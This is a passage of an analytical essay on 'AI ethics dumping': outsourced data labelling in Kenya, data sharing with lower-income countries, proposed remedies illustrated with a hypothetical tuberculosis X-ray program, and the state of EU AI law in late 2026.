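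Eke's article is mainly about devices that record or stimulate the brain. It has only one sentence on OpenAI and gives no wages, hours or contract terms, so it cannot establish the charge on its own. More broadly, *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI's effects on workers, reports that people who label data and moderate content are generally underpaid by American standards. They have few protections and unstable jobs, and some of their tasks are unpaid. Distressing material can also contribute to burnout and anxiety. *Trauma behind the algorithm*, an analysis of data work with violent content, treats the length, speed and accumulation of exposure as part of the harm, and employers can change all three.

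Ethics dumping in the export sense has to be judged differently for pay and for safeguards. A Kenyan labeller who earns less than an American is not necessarily subject to a double standard, because living costs and ordinary wages differ. A fairer test is whether the wage is enough to live on in Nairobi. But lower living costs don't make violent images less distressing, so safeguards should be compared directly with those at home. A company that would limit exposure to such images and pay for counselling at home, but lets its contractor abroad omit these protections, is dumping ethics in the export sense.

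Research ethics committees protect people who take part in studies, so they are of little help to data labellers. A committee might examine every item in a dataset without ever asking who labelled it. Labellers are workers, and they depend on labour law and on the contract between the client and their employer.

### Income, consent and who benefits

The obvious defence of outsourced labelling is that people want the work. Mohamed and colleagues call the situation "complicated" and accept that labelling can bring economic development and flexible jobs. Someone who takes the job presumably prefers it to the alternatives, and would be worse off if the client left to avoid criticism. Anyone who objects to the low pay has to take this seriously.

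But people may accept a job because it is better than their other options, even if its terms are unfair. A large client can usually move its contract to another country more easily than a labeller can find another employer, so the labeller has little bargaining power. Mohamed and colleagues argue that companies profit in this way from inequalities that colonial rule helped to create. Consent also depends on what workers know beforehand. A worker who agrees to "label text" has not agreed to read descriptions of violence all day.

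The approval of local authorities is a weaker defence, especially for data. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues describe foreign technology companies that give African governments free AI tools in exchange for access to citizens' data. Those citizens may never hear of the deal. According to *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health*, health systems may also agree to share data under pressure from funders and without understanding what will happen to the intellectual property. In the article's example, scientists rapidly sequenced Ebola samples from West African patients and shared the results, which helped them develop a vaccine, but African institutions owned little of the resulting intellectual property.

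A vaccine against Ebola greatly benefits the region where the samples came from, whoever owns the patents. That benefit does not settle whether the gains were divided fairly, because the institutions that supplied the samples could reasonably have asked for a share of the rights or a say in the price.

Weak law also doesn't show that lawmakers accept a practice, though perhaps it once did. Eke counts more than 30 African countries with data protection laws or regulations. If a company breaks one of these laws and an underfunded regulator fails to act, the country has not accepted the practice.

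The argument that this work provides income is strongest for labelling, where workers at least receive a wage. It does not apply to the testing of political tools on voters, who were not paid and had no chance to refuse.

### Whether responsibility moves as well

Like the children in the Golden Rice study, most of the people harmed in these cases were given no new responsibility, so "exploitation" is the better word for the treatment of an underpaid labeller. This is an inference from Bélisle-Pipon and Victor's definition of the transfer sense, and they do not make the argument themselves.

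Subcontracting can change this, because a client that hires a local firm to employ labellers may also leave that firm to protect them. The firm then has to fund counselling and reasonable working hours out of a price it had little power to negotiate. If the client's price and deadline make proper care impossible, the client has passed on a duty without the means to meet it. The transfer sense then describes the relationship between the two companies, while the labeller bears the harm. This would not excuse a local firm that could afford better conditions but kept the money.

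Labellers decide whether a sentence is hateful or a picture too violent, using definitions that the client wrote and that become part of the system's embedded values. If an employer penalises labellers for misreading vague instructions, it holds them responsible for norms they had no part in setting. Clear instructions and a way to question them would remove much of the unfairness, even if the pay stayed the same.

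The voice companies are the most concrete example of the overlap. The Argentine firm left ethics review to its partners' committees, and in Kenya a partner also managed consent on paper. This can be sensible, because local staff know the language and the patients better than a head office in Argentina does. But the partner needs to know what the company will do with the recordings and must be free to refuse. Otherwise, the company would be exporting a questionable practice and leaving its partner to answer for it.

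## The remedies he proposes and how far they reach

In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Bélisle-Pipon and Victor list four remedies: giving users power over the systems they use, involving affected people in writing norms, harmonising guidelines while leaving room for local variation, and establishing clear accountability. Their discussion develops three of these but gives harmonised guidelines only a few lines. They describe the remedies as "scattered across AI ethics discourse" and don't claim to have invented them.

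The remedies seldom specify who should do what, so an invented example may help. A company in a rich country offers a public hospital in a lower-middle-income country a program that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The company trained it mostly on patients from its own country. The hospital has two radiologists and no data scientist. The division of duties below is inferred from the paper.

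| Remedy | Maker | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull deployment | Adapt the program to a need the hospital has confirmed, and accept a refusal | Decide whether it needs the program, and try it on its own past X-rays | Say where it fits badly with the work |
| Participation | Answer objections while it can still change the design | Give staff and patients a say before buying | Take part, in paid time |
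| Common rules with local variation | Meet the same safety standard as at home | Settle local details, such as how patients are told | Report rules that don't work in practice |
| Oversight | Keep records, disclose faults, repair or withdraw the program | Investigate reports and suspend the program if necessary | Report suspicious results and answer for their own judgement |

### Pull deployment and the right to refuse

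Bélisle-Pipon and Victor want pull deployment to replace the push deployment they criticise in hospitals. In pull deployment, users adopt a system to meet needs they have confirmed, help to design or adapt it, and can refuse it. This mainly addresses the premise that the people who set a system's values seldom live with its effects.

Pull deployment would start with the tuberculosis patients the hospital currently fails. Faster X-ray reading might help them if they go untreated because the radiologists are weeks behind, but it won't if the pharmacy has run out of drugs.

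A right to refuse the program does a hospital little good if refusing is too difficult. A donor might offer the program only with a new X-ray machine, so that refusing one means losing both, or the health ministry might already have bought it for every hospital. Co-design also takes time, which two overworked radiologists don't have. Unless the company or a donor pays for that time, co-design adds to the workload it is meant to reduce. The company may also decide that adapting the program for one poor hospital isn't worth the money, and sell it elsewhere.

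Bélisle-Pipon and Victor give decision rights jointly to local users and community representatives, as if they would agree. The hospital's director may want the program because it saves money, while the radiologists distrust it and the patients want a quick answer. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor don't say whose refusal counts.

Bélisle-Pipon (2025) returns to the question of who chooses a hospital's tools in *Prove AI Can't Care First*, a post of 26 May 2025 on the blog Impact Ethics. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, had told staff to prove that AI could not do a job before asking to hire anyone, and Bélisle-Pipon imagines a Canadian hospital adopting the same rule. He accepts AI for claims processing and for flagging anomalies in scans, but asks who decides which tasks are "AI-appropriate", and by whose standards. He wants hospitals to judge tools by how well they preserve dignity and relationships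 as well as by speed. He never mentions ethics dumping in the post, but he raises the same concern as in the paper about values that enter a hospital through its purchases. Lütke's rule is also close to the opposite of pull deployment, because it requires proof that a human worker is needed rather than proof that the new system is.

### Participation and the TRUST code

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor want affected people to take part whenever someone writes an AI guideline, sets purchasing rules, assesses a system's impact or drafts a law. This responds to the complaint that people must uphold norms they did not help write. They model this on the code of conduct that the TRUST project completed in 2018.

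The code, first called the *Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings* (Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues, 2019), has 23 short articles grouped under fairness, respect, care and honesty. Researchers must work out with local partners whether a study is locally relevant, and include communities from planning to evaluation wherever possible. They need approval from a research ethics committee in the host country, if one exists, even if a committee at home has already approved the study. They must also agree on a complaints procedure with local partners before they start. If they and the local stakeholders can't agree on an acceptable way to do the research, it should not take place.

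That last rule is a real right of refusal, and the drafting was also participatory. *The TRUST Code* (TRUST, 2018), as it is now known, lists members of the South African San Institute and of a health organisation in Nairobi among its authors.

Each institution chooses whether to adopt the code, which gains force mainly through funders' requirements. The European Commission made it a mandatory reference document for Horizon 2020, its research funding programme at the time. A European partnership that funds clinical trials in sub-Saharan Africa followed, and Schroeder reported that its applicants would have to show how the code applied to their work. By December 2025 the main adopters included funders, universities and publishers, but no major AI developer.

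The code would apply in the hospital's case if the company wanted to use a grant from one of these funders to study the program on local patients. It would not cover an ordinary sale. A health ministry or donor could cover such sales by writing similar conditions into its purchasing contracts, since a company that doesn't need a research grant may still need the ministry or donor as a customer.

### Evidence on participation

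Bélisle-Pipon helped test support for participation in an earlier study. Couture, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Population Health and the Public's Role*, surveyed 11 citizens and 10 experts online, in French, in March and April 2022. All but one agreed that citizens must be involved in governing AI in population health, and the other was neutral. Participants variously suggested informing citizens, consulting them, letting them share in decisions and involving them in the design of AI systems.

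The participants did not want citizens to outrank everyone else. Five of the 21 considered citizens' contribution more important than politicians', and only one considered it less important. But eight considered it less important than population health specialists', and none considered it more important.

This is weak evidence for the remedy. The researchers recruited the citizens through social media and academic mailing lists, and 17 of the 21 participants had a university degree. Couture and colleagues acknowledge that such a panel was likely to favour citizen involvement. They also measured whether people liked the idea of participation, not whether it improved any decision. The participants were lukewarm about the one practical tool on offer, a digital app for involving citizens. Their strongest doubt was whether it could measure public attitudes rigorously, and some expected only people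 already interested in the subject to use it.

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor themselves warn that even robust public engagement often suffers from tokenism, because the people who run it cannot turn marginal voices into practical reforms. One cause is that engagement comes too late, as with AuroraAI's ethics board, and another is lack of power. Patients could attend ten hospital meetings about the X-ray program and still change nothing if the hospital had already signed the contract.

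Irfan and Sirvent (2025) propose a stronger version in *Rethinking expertise in artificial intelligence ethics for global health*, with standing councils in hospitals and health ministries. Community organisations would nominate candidates with relevant experience, such as disabled people, migrants and community health workers, and a lottery would select the members. Members would receive stipends and childcare. The council could block a pilot, set limits on error rates and patients' costs, require audit rights in the contract, and suspend a tool that did too much harm. Technical experts would normally advise without voting.

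The council would have the power that consultation usually lacks, but nobody has yet shown that this design works. Irfan and Sirvent expect the objection that safety depends on technical knowledge, and reply that such knowledge is necessary but not sufficient. That is true, but a council that sets a maximum error rate needs somebody independent to measure the errors, and the X-ray company may be the only one with the data. If the council approves the program on the company's word and patients come to harm, the company can point to the council's consent, which would shift responsibility onto the people that participation was supposed to protect.

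### Common rules with room for local variation

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor want "ethical localization and on-the-ground improvisation" inside harmonised frameworks. This responds to their complaint that distant experts impose one set of norms on very different places. They don't say who would write the shared norms or how far a community could depart from them.

Some evidence suggests that the same principle means different things in different places. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 AI experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica and New Zealand. The experts tended to describe privacy as something a group has, transparency as a way to earn trust, and fairness as equal access and representation. Common frameworks more often treat privacy as an individual right, transparency as technical disclosure, and fairness as equal outcomes.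 The sample is small, and experts can't speak for whole cultures, but the difference over privacy could matter to the hospital. If the program's results revealed that one village had a high rate of tuberculosis, its people might face stigma even if nobody published a name, and a rule that protected only individual records wouldn't prevent that.

Local variation is risky because exporters of unethical research exploit it. The X-ray company could skip proper consent and call it an adaptation to local custom. The TRUST code has a limit that the 2024 paper lacks. Under Article 14, researchers should not do work in a poorer place if a rich country would prohibit or severely restrict it. Exceptions may be possible where local conditions justify them, for example if the disease being studied doesn't occur in rich countries, but researchers must explain them publicly. Under Article 23, weaker local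 data protection never excuses a risk to privacy.

The same approach would suit AI. The hospital might reasonably ask for a program that flags more patients than it would in Europe, and accept more false alarms, because tuberculosis is common and patients it misses can infect others. That is a local choice about values. Releasing the program without testing it on local patients would lower the standard, and the company should have to justify that in public or not do it.

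Countries will find it hard to agree on the common rules. Brown, Larasati and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI and power*, describe how countries cooperate more easily on technical standards than on ethics. They also discuss the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become global norms because of the EU's influence. This strengthens protection of rights, but it also spreads a European idea of ethics to people who had no vote on it. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor would presumably welcome the stronger protection but object that these people had no say.

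### Oversight, and the clinician who has to answer

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor start from the premise that powerful parties leave others to answer for their systems, so they call for independent bodies that can investigate breaches of ethics and impose sanctions. They also want transparency, redress for people harmed, and a culture of vigilance among developers.

An oversight body can fail because it lacks money or experts, or because the company controls the records. It also needs precise rules. A regulator can fine a company for failing to report a known fault, but hardly for insufficient "fairness". Bélisle-Pipon and Victor criticise existing guidelines for being vague in this way.

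Investigators would also have to resist blaming the person closest to the decision. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that organisations often use a required human check to protect themselves legally, so that the person who approved an action takes the blame for the system. They are writing about AI agents that act with little supervision, but their conditions for real oversight also apply to the X-ray program. The person checking needs to know why the system reached its result, have time to evaluate it, and be able to refuse it without the system bypassing that refusal.

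A radiologist who has these can fairly be held responsible for overlooking an obvious shadow on a lung, but not for the program's poor performance on images from an older X-ray machine, which the company could have discovered by testing. The hospital is responsible for the workload and for continuing to use the program after staff have reported a problem.

In *When AI Rents Humans*, posted on 23 February, Bélisle-Pipon (2026) describes clinicians in a similar position. He starts from RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents hire people to do physical tasks, and argues that health care has long divided clinical work into small measurable units in the same way. He fears a class of "care technicians" who answer to an algorithm instead of the patient. He writes that clinicians suffer moral injury when they must violate their own standards to meet demands they "neither designed nor control".

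That phrase is very close to the 2024 argument, but again he doesn't use the term "ethics dumping". The main complaint in the paper is that institutions give people too much responsibility, whereas in the post it is that they take away the room for judgement that makes responsibility meaningful. Both can happen at once, and a clinician who loses discretion but keeps the blame is worse off than one who faces either problem alone. The post is an opinion piece and offers no data on how often this happens.

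### What EU law requires in late 2026

The EU has regulators with powers like those proposed in the paper, but many of the rules they are supposed to enforce do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date applies to medical devices, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The EU blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities for the postponement.

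The postponed duties include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Most of them fall on the makers of AI systems. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk system will have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the argument about AI ethics dumping, employers should do almost exactly this.

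European hospitals will have to wait for the new duties to take effect, and some systems may stay exempt for longer. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can generally keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Medical device law applies in the meantime. The rules may also change again. A Commission proposal of December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

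One duty that already applies has become weaker. The AI Act originally required makers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July they have only had to take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level. The EU wanted to spare smaller firms a burden, and it told the Commission and national governments to help with training. The change makes things easier for a small clinic, but it means that a nurse who has to supervise a program she doesn't understand can no longer hold her employer to the original requirement.

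Enforcement has begun for the rules already in force, which cover prohibited uses, transparency, AI literacy and general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU's AI Office can investigate and fine companies, but it has exclusive powers mainly over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. National authorities would normally oversee a specialist X-ray program in a European hospital.

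The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped patients seek compensation when they could not examine how the program worked. It would have created duties to disclose evidence and "rebuttable presumptions", according to the law firm Freshfields in *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*. In some cases, a court would have assumed that the defendant had breached a duty, or that the breach had caused the harm, unless the defendant proved otherwise. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

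The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024, as Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* notes, so patients can still bring claims over defective products. Ordinary law can also work without special rules for AI. Medsker and Virmani cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay C$812 to a passenger its chatbot had misinformed, even though the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. But that passenger knew what had gone wrong and could take the company to a tribunal in Canada, while a patient whose tuberculosis the program missed may not know that anyone used it, let alone that it made a mistake.

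### Across borders

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor describe AI ethics dumping as a global problem, but they name no treaty, international regulator or means of enforcing a decision in another country. This is the largest gap in their remedies. The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley explains. If the X-ray company also sells in Europe, the hospital may benefit from the documentation and testing that EU law will require. But the tests would concern use in Europe, and a European regulator would have no obvious duty to investigate a missed diagnosis elsewhere. The Act would generally not apply to a company that sold the program only outside the EU.

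The host country can pass its own law, but it may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets there. The country's best option is to stop buying the program. A small country that does this alone loses more than the company does, so several countries buying together would have a better chance of obtaining local testing, access to records and a fund for injured patients. They could secure these terms by contract, without a treaty, if a court or arbitrator could enforce the contract where the company has its money.

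All four remedies also focus on the people who use a system or live with its effects. If the company sent the labelling of its training X-rays to a badly paid contractor in a third country, the hospital could test the program, consult its patients and negotiate an excellent contract without hearing of the labellers. Protecting the labellers would require a regulator with power to inspect the company's contractors, or a buyer who asked about them.
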